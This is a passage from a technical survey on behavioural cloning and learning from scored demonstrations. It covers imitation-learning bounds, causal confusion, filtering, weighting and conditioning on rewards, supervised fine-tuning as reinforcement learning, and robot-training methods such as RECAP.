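In an episode's probability, the factors for the first state and for how the world responds are the same for every policy. Minimising the log-likelihood loss over all decisions therefore picks the policy that makes the recorded episodes most probable. This is maximum-likelihood estimation from $n$ independent episodes, and its accuracy depends on the number of episodes, not on their length.

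A short calculation shows where $\log|\Pi|/n$ comes from. Let $p$ be the expert's distribution over episodes and $q$ that of another candidate. Their squared Hellinger distance, $D^2 = \sum(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2$, is 0 if $p$ and $q$ are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. For an episode recorded from the expert, the average of $\sqrt{q/p}$ is at most $1 - D^2/2$. For $n$ independent episodes, the average of the product of these ratios is at most $(1-D^2/2)^n$, which is no larger than $e^{-nD^2/2}$.

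The candidate's likelihood can exceed the expert's only if that product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, this has probability at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. There are at most $|\Pi|$ candidates, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, none with $D^2$ above $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ has a higher likelihood than the expert. This step requires a realisable expert, because the expert's higher likelihood rules out bad candidates only if the expert is also a candidate.

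To turn this distance into lost reward, Foster and colleagues consider whether the clone departs from the expert at least once in an episode. Departing can reduce the episode's reward by at most $R$. Until the first departure, both visit the same states. The probability of a departure is therefore the same whether the expert or the clone is in control, so a clone that rarely departs from the expert in whole recorded episodes will rarely do so when it acts alone. For a deterministic expert, this probability is at most $4D^2$.

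The horizon can still matter through $R$ and $|\Pi|$. If each decision earns up to 1, then $R = H$ and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon. In the worst case, no method can improve on that growth, even if it queries the expert during training. $\log|\Pi|$ also grows with the horizon if the model has separate parameters for every step, but neural networks normally share parameters across steps. Experts who act randomly require more data, because the error generally shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that, with normalised rewards, longer episodes did not increase the clone's shortfall.

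This guarantee does not cover experts that the model cannot represent, and if the expert is noisy, it ensures only a close copy of the noisy behaviour. Human behaviour can be hard to represent. Park and Levine built simulated robot tasks with scripted demonstrators that, like people, move smoothly, vary their strategies and occasionally make and correct mistakes. Policies kept improving up to about half a billion parameters, roughly a thousand times the usual size for older scripted data, even though they received exact positions and didn't have to interpret images.

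Park and Levine could also generate unlimited fresh demonstrations, which rules out a shortage of data as the cause of failure. On two tasks, policies that chose each action from the current state failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did much better. This may be because the demonstrator follows a plan that the current state doesn't reveal, so a policy that sees only that state cannot represent the demonstrator's behaviour. When Park and Levine had the scripted demonstrator make a new plan at every step, the gap between the two kinds of policy shrank but didn't close, so compounding errors may also play a part.

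### Mistakes are scattered

A clone can do better than a fallible actor if it favours the actor's most common choices. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in human chess games, using only games by players below a certain rating. They then lowered the sampling temperature, which shifts probability towards the clone's most likely moves. With temperature near zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500.

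Zhang and colleagues prove that when all the experts contribute equally in every situation, the clone can't outscore the best of them without sharpening. Its policy is the average of the experts' policies, so its expected score is the average of their scores. Sharpening acts as a majority vote. If players blunder in different positions, the good move can still be the most common choice in each. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, sharpening increased agreement with the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 23% to 30% of moves. The expected chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions.

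The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that this relationship does not hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. Moves also varied less in the data that included stronger players, although the researchers could measure this only in common positions.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested majority voting with invented facts. Each simulated expert held some true and some false beliefs and wrote short texts about them. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, on these texts. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the sharpened model answered over 80% of questions correctly. Without sharpening, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

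This worked because the experts' errors were independent. On a typical question, about 20 of them agreed on the true answer while the other 80 gave many different false ones. But real people often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out. A clone may still outperform them if they mostly write about what they know, because then most of the text on each subject comes from people who are right about it.

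In the three-action example, sharpening makes the clone worse because the actor's most common action is -1, which the critic scores lowest. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales them to sum to 1. Lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of -1 from 0.5 to 0.66 and cuts the clone's average score from -0.3 to -0.55. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the average falls to -1. A hundred actors with the same habits would produce the same clone. But if the actor took +1 with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.3, the average would rise from +0.1 to +1 as $\tau$ approached zero. Sharpening works when the actor's most common action in a state is the one the critic scores highest, which the recording alone does not show.

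*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that works even when good actions are a small minority. It uses records of who took each action. If demonstrators differ in skill, patterns in who takes which actions can separate the actions into two groups, one good and one bad. The method did well in simulated control tasks even when every demonstrator acted optimally only 5–15% of the time. However, the records don't show which group is good, so the learner needs at least one answer from an expert. The learner also has to practise in the environment, which plain cloning doesn't require.

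### The actor and the learner see the same things

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a clone can match the expert if no unrecorded factor affects both the expert's actions and the results. This condition may not hold if the expert and the clone can see different things. Cloning can also fail when the clone's input includes side effects of the actor's behaviour.

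*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict most braking from the light, because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light never starts braking. This error, in which the clone treats an effect of an action as its cause, is called causal confusion. With the dashboard masked, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians.

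To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in several control tasks. In the video game Pong, this made the clone predict unseen expert actions more accurately but score lower when it played. They also cite a driving study by Wang and colleagues that compared two networks, identical except that one received the car's past positions. That network had a lower prediction error (0.834 against 0.989) but averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

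These failures do not contradict the horizon-free theorem, because the theorem concerns entire episodes. A network that relies on the brake light is wrong mainly in the first frame of each braking manoeuvre. Those frames are a tiny fraction of the total, but the error can occur in every episode that requires braking, so per-frame accuracy gives little indication of it.

In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a cloned drone pilot chose the same type of movement as the expert in 98% of unseen frames, yet completed none of its 60 missions. The expert's commands changed so little between consecutive frames that repeating the last command fitted the data almost exactly. The clone agreed with the expert in only 57% of frames from situations that another learner had flown into.

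More data may not help. Park and Levine found that, even with unlimited demonstrations, giving policies their recent history as input could improve the fit to the data and still reduce success. They don't know whether the policies were copying their previous action or whether a larger input can be unfamiliar in more ways. Rescaling the inputs, which leaves the information unchanged, also had a large effect on success but barely changed the losses.

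*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists related failures, such as driving policies that stay stopped because stopped cars usually stay stopped, and robots that respond to the camera angle instead of the instruction. The only general remedy so far is to query an expert while the learner acts, which is labour-intensive. Otherwise, each failure has needed its own remedy. De Haan and colleagues' remedy also needs outside information. They train one network on many random subsets of the inputs, then find the right subset by querying an expert or measuring the reward each version earns.

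The actor may also know something the learner doesn't. Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* that this makes clones overconfident. Suppose support staff can see whether a customer's account is active, but the log contains only the conversations. Seventy per cent of accounts are active, and the staff always give the right answer without having to check. From the conversation alone, the best clone says "active" 70% of the time and "suspended" 30% of the time, and sounds equally sure in both cases. It is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

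In general, if $z$ is the hidden fact, the clone learns

$$\pi(a|s) = \sum_z p(z|s)\,\pi_{\text{actor}}(a|s,z).$$

The clone in effect guesses $z$ and then acts as if the guess were an observation. If the critic gives +1 for a right answer, -3 for a wrong one and 0 for checking first, the clone averages 0.58 - 3 × 0.42 = -0.68. Checking would score higher, but the clone never checks because the staff never did.

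Gao connects this to the false statements GPT-3 made up, and notes that such a model's output gives no sign that it is a guess. The opposite can happen when the model has more knowledge than the people it copies. A clone with better mental arithmetic than theirs would still use a calculator as often as they did. Gao points out that reinforcement learning encourages calibration, because too much or too little confidence lowers the reward, but a badly chosen reward can cause other failures.

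### Cloning against offline reinforcement learning

When a log includes rewards, developers can ignore them and clone the actions, or they can use offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy for high reward from a fixed log of states, actions and rewards. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared the two in theory and on robot, maze and Atari tasks in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*. They found that offline reinforcement learning can do significantly better when rewards are sparse or the data are noisy. On long tasks, offline reinforcement learning with sufficiently noisy data could even beat cloning an expert. A plausible reason is that noisy data show both mistakes and recoveries, and the rewards help to distinguish them.

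Cloning has since become more competitive. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports experiments on D4RL, a standard collection of logged data, in which clones with more expressive policies performed about as well as many popular offline reinforcement learning methods. On medium-quality data from a simulated one-legged hopper, plain cloning scored 52.9, a more expressive clone 71.7, and the offline method TD3+BC 59.3. But another offline method, MoRel, scored 95.4, so much better behaviour could be learned from the same data than either clone achieved.

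Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recommends cloning as the first baseline in any study of offline reinforcement learning. If a sophisticated algorithm can't beat cloning, the log may contain too little information for reliable improvement, or the algorithm may be overfitting its estimates of how good actions are.

Many offline algorithms include some cloning. They add an imitation term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, because their value estimates are less reliable for actions that nobody took. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that such a policy falls short of the best one when the recorded actions are suboptimal. Suppose, for example, that an action $a$ scores $-a^2$, so the best action is 0, and the recorded action is always 2. A learner that maximises $\lambda$ times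 the score minus the squared distance from the recorded action will choose $2/(1+\lambda)$, which is 1 for $\lambda = 1$, 0.2 for $\lambda = 9$, and never 0 for any finite $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ weakens the effect of the imitation term, but it also makes the policy depend more on value estimates for actions that were not recorded.

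## Filtering, weighting and conditioning on scores

The imitation term in these algorithms treats all recorded actions alike. If a critic has scored the actions, a developer can keep the cloning loss and use the scores to determine what the model copies. *Filtering* drops the low-scored actions and clones the rest. *Weighting* keeps every action but multiplies its loss by a positive number that grows with its score. *Conditioning* gives the model the score as an extra input during training, then sets that input to a high score when the model acts. All three methods require the critic to score actions but not to correct them.

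### One formula for three methods

For $N$ recorded decisions with weights $w_i \ge 0$, the weighted cloning loss is

$$L_w(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i|s_i).$$

An action with a weight of 2 affects this loss exactly as if it appeared twice in the recording. Weighted cloning is therefore plain cloning of a recording with altered frequencies. If the actor takes action $a$ in some state with probability $p(a)$, the model converges to

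$$q(a) = \frac{p(a)\,w(a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,w(b)}.$$

Filtering is the case where every weight is 0 or 1. Conditioning leads to the same formula through Bayes' rule. Suppose action $a$ receives the label "good" with probability $P(\text{good}|a)$. If a model learns to predict actions from the state and the label, its distribution over actions given "good" will converge to $p(a)\,P(\text{good}|a)/P(\text{good})$, where the weight is the action's chance of receiving that label.

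With unlimited data, training only on good actions produces the same policy as training on all the actions with their scores and then conditioning on a good score. With limited data the two policies can differ, because the conditioned model also trains on the bad actions and can learn whatever they have in common with the good ones.

A popular choice of weight is $\exp(s(a)/\lambda)$, where $s(a)$ is the critic's score and $\lambda$ a positive number that the developer picks. It solves a specific problem, which is to find the policy with the highest average score after a penalty for departing from the actor:

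$$\max_q \; \sum_a q(a)\,s(a) - \lambda\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

To see this, let $q^*(a) = p(a)\exp(s(a)/\lambda)/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $s(a) = \lambda\log\big(q^*(a)/p(a)\big) + \lambda\log Z$. Substituting this for the score turns the objective into

$$\lambda\log Z - \lambda\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{q^*(a)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence from $q$ to $q^*$, which is smallest when $q = q^*$. The best policy is therefore the actor's policy times $\exp(s/\lambda)$, rescaled. A large $\lambda$ keeps the model close to the actor, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model takes only the highest-scoring action in the recording.

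In the three-action example, the methods give these results:

| Method | Probability of -1 | Probability of 0 | Probability of +1 | Average score | Effective examples per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | -0.30 | 100 |
| Exponential weights, λ = 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 85 |
| Exponential weights, λ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 57 |
| Exponential weights, λ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 30 |
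| Filter: drop negative scores | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50 |
| Filter: keep positive scores | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 20 |

The last column estimates how many equally weighted examples would be as informative as 100 weighted ones, using the standard formula $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. Keeping only positive scores gives the intended policy here but discards 80% of the recording. With a large network and a small dataset, losing that data can outweigh the benefit of the better target.

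With exponential weights, adding the same number to every score in a state doesn't change the policy there, because the extra factor cancels. A developer can therefore weight actions by their advantage, which is the score minus the actor's average score in that state. This advantage weighting stops states where every action scores well from dominating the training.

Using the scores themselves as weights lacks this property. If the critic in the example scored from 0 to 2 instead of from -1 to +1, the model's average on the original scale would be 0.57. If the critic had the same opinion of the actions but scored from 1 to 3, the average would be 0.06. With the original scores as weights, one action would have a negative weight, which pushes the model away from that action and needs a different kind of loss.

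All three methods also give $q(a) = 0$ whenever $p(a) = 0$, however large the weight. If the actor had never gone right in the three-action example, no weights could raise the average score above zero. With squared error, the model outputs a weighted average of the recorded actions, which can't lie beyond the most extreme of them. A neural network may still produce a missing action by generalising from other states, but the loss doesn't require it to.

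*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a related trade-off in language models. Removing bad examples keeps the training objective bounded, which prevents the model from collapsing. But it also keeps the model close to the data, which limits how much the model can improve before someone has to collect new answers.

### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

Developers who fine-tune a language model on answers they have checked are filtering, even if they don't think of it as using feedback. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, build on older work to show that such fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on the expected reward.

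For one prompt, let $p(y)$ be the actor's probability of giving answer $y$ and $q(y)$ the model's. Let the reward $r(y)$ be 1 if the critic accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. If the model gives only answers that the actor sometimes gives, its expected reward is

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,r(y) = \sum_y p(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,r(y).$$

For every positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio $q(y)/p(y)$ gives

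$$J(q) \ge c + c\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}\big[\log q(y)\big] - c\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}\big[\log p(y)\big],$$

where $c$ is the share of the actor's answers that the critic accepts and the averages run over those answers. Training can change only the middle term, which is the filtered cloning loss with its sign reversed, multiplied by $c$. Reducing that loss therefore raises a floor under the expected reward.

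Without a filter, the derivation still works, but it counts every answer the actor gave as a success. It therefore gives a lower bound on a reward that is unrelated to the critic.

The inequality holds with equality only at $u = 1$, so the bound is tight when the model gives the accepted answers as often as the actor did. It loosens as the model improves on the actor. Suppose the critic accepts only +1 in the three-action example, so $c = 0.2$. At the start, the expected reward and the bound are both 0.2. When the model chooses +1 half the time, the reward is 0.5 and the bound is 0.38. When it always chooses +1, the reward is 1 and the bound is 0.52. If only 1% of the actor's answers were acceptable, the bound for a perfect model would be 0.056.

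A loose bound does no harm in these examples, because the same policy maximises both quantities. It can matter when a model lacks the capacity to fit every accepted answer. Raising the probability of one accepted answer from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces the loss as much as raising that of another from 0.5 to 1, because both probabilities double. But if the two answers belong to different prompts, the first change adds 0.01 to the expected reward for its prompt, while the second adds 0.5. Training on the filtered loss can therefore use much of the model's capacity on answers it will still rarely give.

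*GFT* (2026) and *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) reach the same conclusion by analysing the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. The gradient for fine-tuning on one accepted answer equals the gradient for reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing that answer exactly, multiplied by $1/q(y)$, which becomes huge when the model gives the answer a low probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* identifies this factor as a main reason why fine-tuned models generalise worse than models trained with reinforcement learning.

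Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting each accepted answer by $q(y)/p(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the model's current probability of that answer, so answers that the model has come to favour count for more. These ratios can become extreme, and *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the method as clipping them to between 0.2 and 1.8. On a curated set of reasoning examples, the weighted method outperformed plain fine-tuning, solving 66.7% of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Dynamic fine-tuning, a simpler method from *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiplies the loss by the model's own probability, which cancels the factor $1/q(y)$.

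Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that dynamic fine-tuning has a tighter bound than plain fine-tuning whenever the model's probabilities differ between accepted answers. They also found a weakness in dynamic fine-tuning. It gives more weight to answers that are already probable under the model, which makes them even more probable, so the model concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. They added a penalty for drifting from the original model and compared the methods after training on 10,000 examples. The medical results are for Llama 2 and the mathematics results for Qwen2.5, both with seven billion parameters.

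| Training | Average accuracy, medical questions | Average accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.4% | 16.7% |
| Weighted by the model's own probability | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| The same, with a penalty for drift | 42.0% | 28.8% |

The weights helped greatly in mathematics, but in medicine they left the model worse than it was before training. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the models' prior knowledge, since weights based on the model's own probability work well only where that probability is reliable. With 30,000 mathematics examples, the version without the penalty scored slightly higher (27.7% against 27.2%). The penalty also more than doubled the memory needed for training.

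*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for almost the opposite of dynamic fine-tuning's weights, which favour answers the model already finds likely. Each example's weight is the reward of 1 minus the model's current probability of success, so an example the model solves 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.1, and one it solves 10% of the time gets 0.9. Which weighting is better probably depends on how reliable the filter is. With a reliable filter, the model can learn the most from difficult examples. But if the filter sometimes accepts wrong answers, a good model will find many of them unlikely, and online self-weighting will emphasise them.

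These refinements still use the critic only to decide which answers to accept. The extra weights come from the model's own probabilities.

### Lucky outcomes

Critics often score results instead of actions, because it is easier to see that a robot dropped a cup than to tell which movement caused it. A developer then filters for attempts that turned out well, or conditions the model on the *return*, the total reward of an attempt. With either method, the model can learn to repeat poor decisions that turned out well by luck.

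Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9, and a second gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The actor chooses each half the time and averages 0.5. If the developer keeps only attempts with the top return of 1, the clone sees only attempts where the second action happened to succeed, so it always chooses that action and averages 0.1. A model conditioned on a return of 1 does the same. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use this example to show that even unlimited data can't correct the mistake.

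Asking for a return of 0.9 would solve it, but choosing the right target requires knowing what return is achievable. In another of their examples, no target makes the model choose the better action every time. Each attempt scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. One action wins 90% of the time, but the actor chooses it only 10% of the time. The other action wins 10% of the time. Each action therefore accounts for half of the recorded wins, so a model conditioned on winning chooses each half the time. It averages 0.5, compared with the actor's 0.18 and the achievable 0.9.

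The second example is less serious because the filter selects for winning, which is exactly the critic's objective. In the gamble, the filter selected for a return of exactly 1 when the objective was a high average. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that when success is the objective, conditioning on it multiplies each action's probability by its chance of success, which can't lower the success rate. If the developer collects new data with the improved policy and repeats the process, an exact version of the method converges to the best policy. In the second example, the average rises to 0.82 in the next round and 0.89 in the one after.

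Eysenbach and colleagues found a different failure when one model learns several goals from shared data. Developers commonly relabel a robot's failed attempt to reach one place as a successful attempt to reach the place where it ended up. This mixes actions taken for different purposes. Suppose there are two goals, and for each goal the right action succeeds 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. After pooling, relabelling and cloning, a robot that always took the right action takes it only 90% of the time, and its success rate falls from 90% to 82%. In the example that Eysenbach and colleagues constructed, performance fell by 13%, and they prove that repeating the process can make a policy steadily worse.

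Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a guarantee for return conditioning. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest probability that an action has something other than its usual result, and $\alpha$ the smallest share of recorded attempts, from any starting state, that achieve the requested return. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and the requested return goes down by the reward already earned, the policy falls short of the request by at most

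$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

In a deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero, and so is the shortfall if data is unlimited. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten steps, the bound on the shortfall is 1.2 out of a possible 10. With a hundred steps, the bound is 120, which is uninformative because the shortfall cannot exceed 100.

Even when a task involves no chance, good returns may be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task in which a developer would need on the order of $10^{H/2}$ attempts to see the returns that reveal the right first move. This happens because return conditioning uses only the return of the whole attempt. If one attempt starts well and ends badly, and another that passes through the same state starts badly and ends well, return conditioning generally can't join the two good halves, but a method that estimates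 the value of each state can.

Scoring an action by its expected result, rather than its actual result, avoids favouring actions that were merely lucky. A learned value function estimates the expected result by averaging over many attempts. Advantages calculated from this function can serve as weights or labels, but their quality depends on the function's accuracy.

### Scores written into the training text

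Conditioning a language model on a score is easy because the score can be part of the text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did this during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in three settings: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for Python code. Automatic classifiers and rules, rather than people, scored each sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. To use the finished model, they started its output with the "good" tag.

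Korbak and colleagues compared conditioning with filtering, with weighting by reward or advantage, and with a loss that penalises bad text. Conditioning gave the best balance between avoiding unwanted text and retaining ability. It reduced the rate of unwanted text up to tenfold compared with ordinary pretraining, and worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same feedback. Filtering has a disadvantage in pretraining, because a model that never sees toxic text learns less about language and may not recognise toxicity in a prompt.

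These were small models, and most developers continued to apply human feedback after pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) revived the idea. It marks harmful passages with a special token and steers the model away from that token during generation. Attempts to elicit harmful answers from the resulting models succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. But *Safety Pretraining* also filtered the data, rewrote unsafe passages and added examples of refusals, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the token.

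### RECAP, a robot that reads its own scores

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used the same approach for physical actions in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, describe a method called RECAP for training a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written command and outputs movements for a robot's arms. Training goes through these steps:

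1. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with a human operator who takes over to correct mistakes. People then label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. A value function learns to predict from the images how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
3. For each recorded action, the value function estimates the advantage from how much more progress the robot made than predicted.
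4. The text "Advantage: positive" goes in front of actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" in front of the rest. Human corrections always get the positive label.
5. The model trains on everything with the usual imitation loss. In use, it receives the positive label.

Amin and colleagues first applied the labelling and training to tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. They then specialised the model for particular tasks by repeating the whole process, starting each time from the pretrained version to prevent drift.

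A yes-or-no label distinguishes actions less finely than a score, but repeated rounds of recording and training can make up for this. In the three-action example, the actor's average is -0.3, so both 0 and +1 have a positive advantage. A model conditioned on a positive advantage would choose 0 with probability 0.6 and +1 with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.4. If the next recording came only from this model, only +1 would still be above average, and the next model would always choose it.

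The trained robots made espresso, assembled cardboard boxes and folded laundry. RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model before it learned from its own attempts. The success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. In a narrower test, the researchers wanted to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

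Amin and colleagues also trained a model with advantage weighting on the data collected for RECAP's final T-shirt and shorts policy. It had a reasonable success rate but was much slower, completing far fewer tasks per hour than RECAP's policy. They point out that weighting discards or nearly ignores much of the data, while conditioning uses all of it. However, the weighted model started from a version pretrained without advantage labels, so some of the difference may come from pretraining.

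Two studies from 2026 suggest that the choice between weighting and conditioning may matter less than what the scores measure and which examples the model sees. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied demonstrations in which people make a mistake, such as a poor grasp, and then try again. A value function that learns from the time left until success tends to predict steady progress even through the mistake. They had annotators mark the moments when a correction began, and trained a value function to give those moments a lower value than the moments before and after. On 20 held-out attempts per task, the new value function ranked the state before a mistake above the state at the retry 74% of the time, against 30% for their version of RECAP's value function.

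They then used each value function to weight the same demonstrations for cloning. Over four tasks with 20 trials each, plain cloning succeeded 41% of the time, cloning weighted by the RECAP-style values 63%, and cloning weighted by the new values 80%. These results show how much the gain from weighting depends on the source of the scores. The experiment did not test conditioning, because all the policies were trained with plain or weighted cloning.

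The other study, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used filtering with up to 96 robots. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and the model cloned only the successes. For each failure, the system took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end, searched the successful attempts for similar situations, and trained the model more often on the matching parts. On a task of packing a phone and its accessories into a box, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

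The researchers' own version of RECAP, starting from the same model, reached 75.0% on phone packing and averaged 11.5 percentage points lower than the filtering method across five tasks. But they gave RECAP only one round of training on a fixed dataset, while the filtering method kept collecting attempts with its latest policy, so this comparison doesn't show that filtering is better than conditioning.

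A test without the search is more informative about filtering. With 16 robots, the full method reached 86.7% on phone packing, while training on all successful attempts equally lowered the model's result from 79.2% to 64.2%. A plausible explanation is that successful attempts mostly contain situations the robot already handles, so filtering on success removes much of the data about difficult ones.

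### Automatic quality scores

Human scores are expensive, so researchers have proposed programs that rate demonstrations by, for example, how smooth or unusual they are. These programs have no access to the critic's judgments, so filtering by their scores helps only if the critic's objections happen to match what the programs measure.

In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (June 2026), Bedi tested seven of these scorers in a simple simulation where a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. Bedi introduced defects into 40% of the demonstrations. In one condition, the defects were subtle, such as shaky movements or a recording that ended early. In the other, the gripper opened too soon and dropped the object on the way. Each scorer ranked the demonstrations, and Bedi trained clones on 150 of those it ranked highest.

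The detection columns give the probability that a scorer ranks a random clean demonstration above a random defective one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column is the clone's success rate in the condition with dropped objects.

| Scorer | What it examines | Detection, subtle defects | Detection, dropped object | Clone's success, dropped object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest (finds outliers) | Actions | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35% |
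| Length | Actions | 0.63 | 0.50 | 39% |
| Smoothness | Actions | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27% |
| Entropy (variety of actions) | Actions | 0.00 | 0.47 | 31% |
| Combination of action features | Actions | 0.00 | 0.29 | 32% |
| Nearest neighbours | States and actions | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48% |
| Agreement with the typical path | States | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37% |
| No filtering | – | – | – | 36% |
| Perfect filtering | – | – | – | 63% |

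None of the scorers that examined only actions detected the dropped objects reliably, and smoothness usually ranked the defective demonstrations higher, since a gripper can open smoothly but too early. Smoothness may still work when jerky movements come with poor skill, as in the human demonstrations that Sojib and colleagues filtered. The dropped objects reduced the clone's performance by 27 percentage points, compared with 17 for the subtle defects. Dropping objects is a systematic error, so it doesn't average out as shaky movements do.

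The two scorers that examined states both detected the dropped objects fairly well, but only the nearest-neighbour scorer clearly improved the clone, and it recovered less than half of the lost performance. Bedi suggests that the other scorer did worse because it compared each demonstration with the average of the whole dataset, including the defective demonstrations.

Bedi chose the two kinds of defect so that one would show up in the actions and the other only in the states, which makes some of the failures unsurprising. The study also used only one simulated task and three training runs per condition. The scores below 36% are within the variation between runs, so they don't establish that a bad filter is worse than no filter.

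## Learning from bad examples and from corrections

Filtering and positive weights can only reduce the influence of an action that the critic scores poorly. To learn from the low score itself, a model needs a loss that can push it away from recorded actions as well as towards them.

### What disapproval leaves open

A low score rules out one action, which helps more when fewer alternatives remain. If a gripper can only open or close and the critic gives opening a low score, the robot should close it. A steering angle can take any value, so ruling out one angle hardly narrows the choice.

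Lowering the probability of a condemned action raises the total probability of the others. Suppose a model starts with the actor's probabilities in the three-action example (0.5 for -1, 0.3 for 0 and 0.2 for +1) and trains only on the critic's disapproval of -1, by lowering the log-probability of that action. The model has one adjustable number per action, and a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. Each training step raises the numbers for 0 and +1 in proportion to their current probabilities, so the number for 0 rises faster. In the long run the model always chooses 0, which avoids -1 but isn't the action the critic wants.

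*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same effect in language models. It cites Ren and Sutherland, who found that one update against an answer moves probability towards the alternatives that were already most likely. This helps if the next most likely answer is a good one.

A correction supplies the missing target, because adding it to the actor's action gives the action the critic wants. For example, if the critic wants +1, the corrections for the actions -1, 0 and +1 are +2, +1 and 0. Plain behavioural cloning on the corrected actions therefore learns the intended policy, even though the actor took the right action only a fifth of the time. The actor's skill then matters only because critics may misjudge large corrections more than small ones.

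### Multiplying the error by the score

Beck and colleagues worked with scores between -1 and +1. Their simplest loss multiplies each squared error by its score:

$$L_{\mathrm{signed}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,\big(a_i - \pi_\theta(s_i)\big)^2.$$

If every score is +1, this is ordinary cloning. A negative score reverses the sign, so the loss falls as the prediction moves away from the recorded action. In the three-action example, a model that predicts $x$ has the loss

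$$-0.5(x+1)^2 + 0.2(x-1)^2 = -0.3x^2 - 1.4x - 0.3.$$

This parabola opens downwards, so it has no minimum. It peaks at about -2.33. From any starting point to the right of the peak, including the clone's output of -0.3, training increases the prediction past +1 and on towards infinity.

The coefficient of $x^2$ is the average score, which is -0.3 here. The same thing happens in any state where the average score is negative, even if a few of the examples are good.

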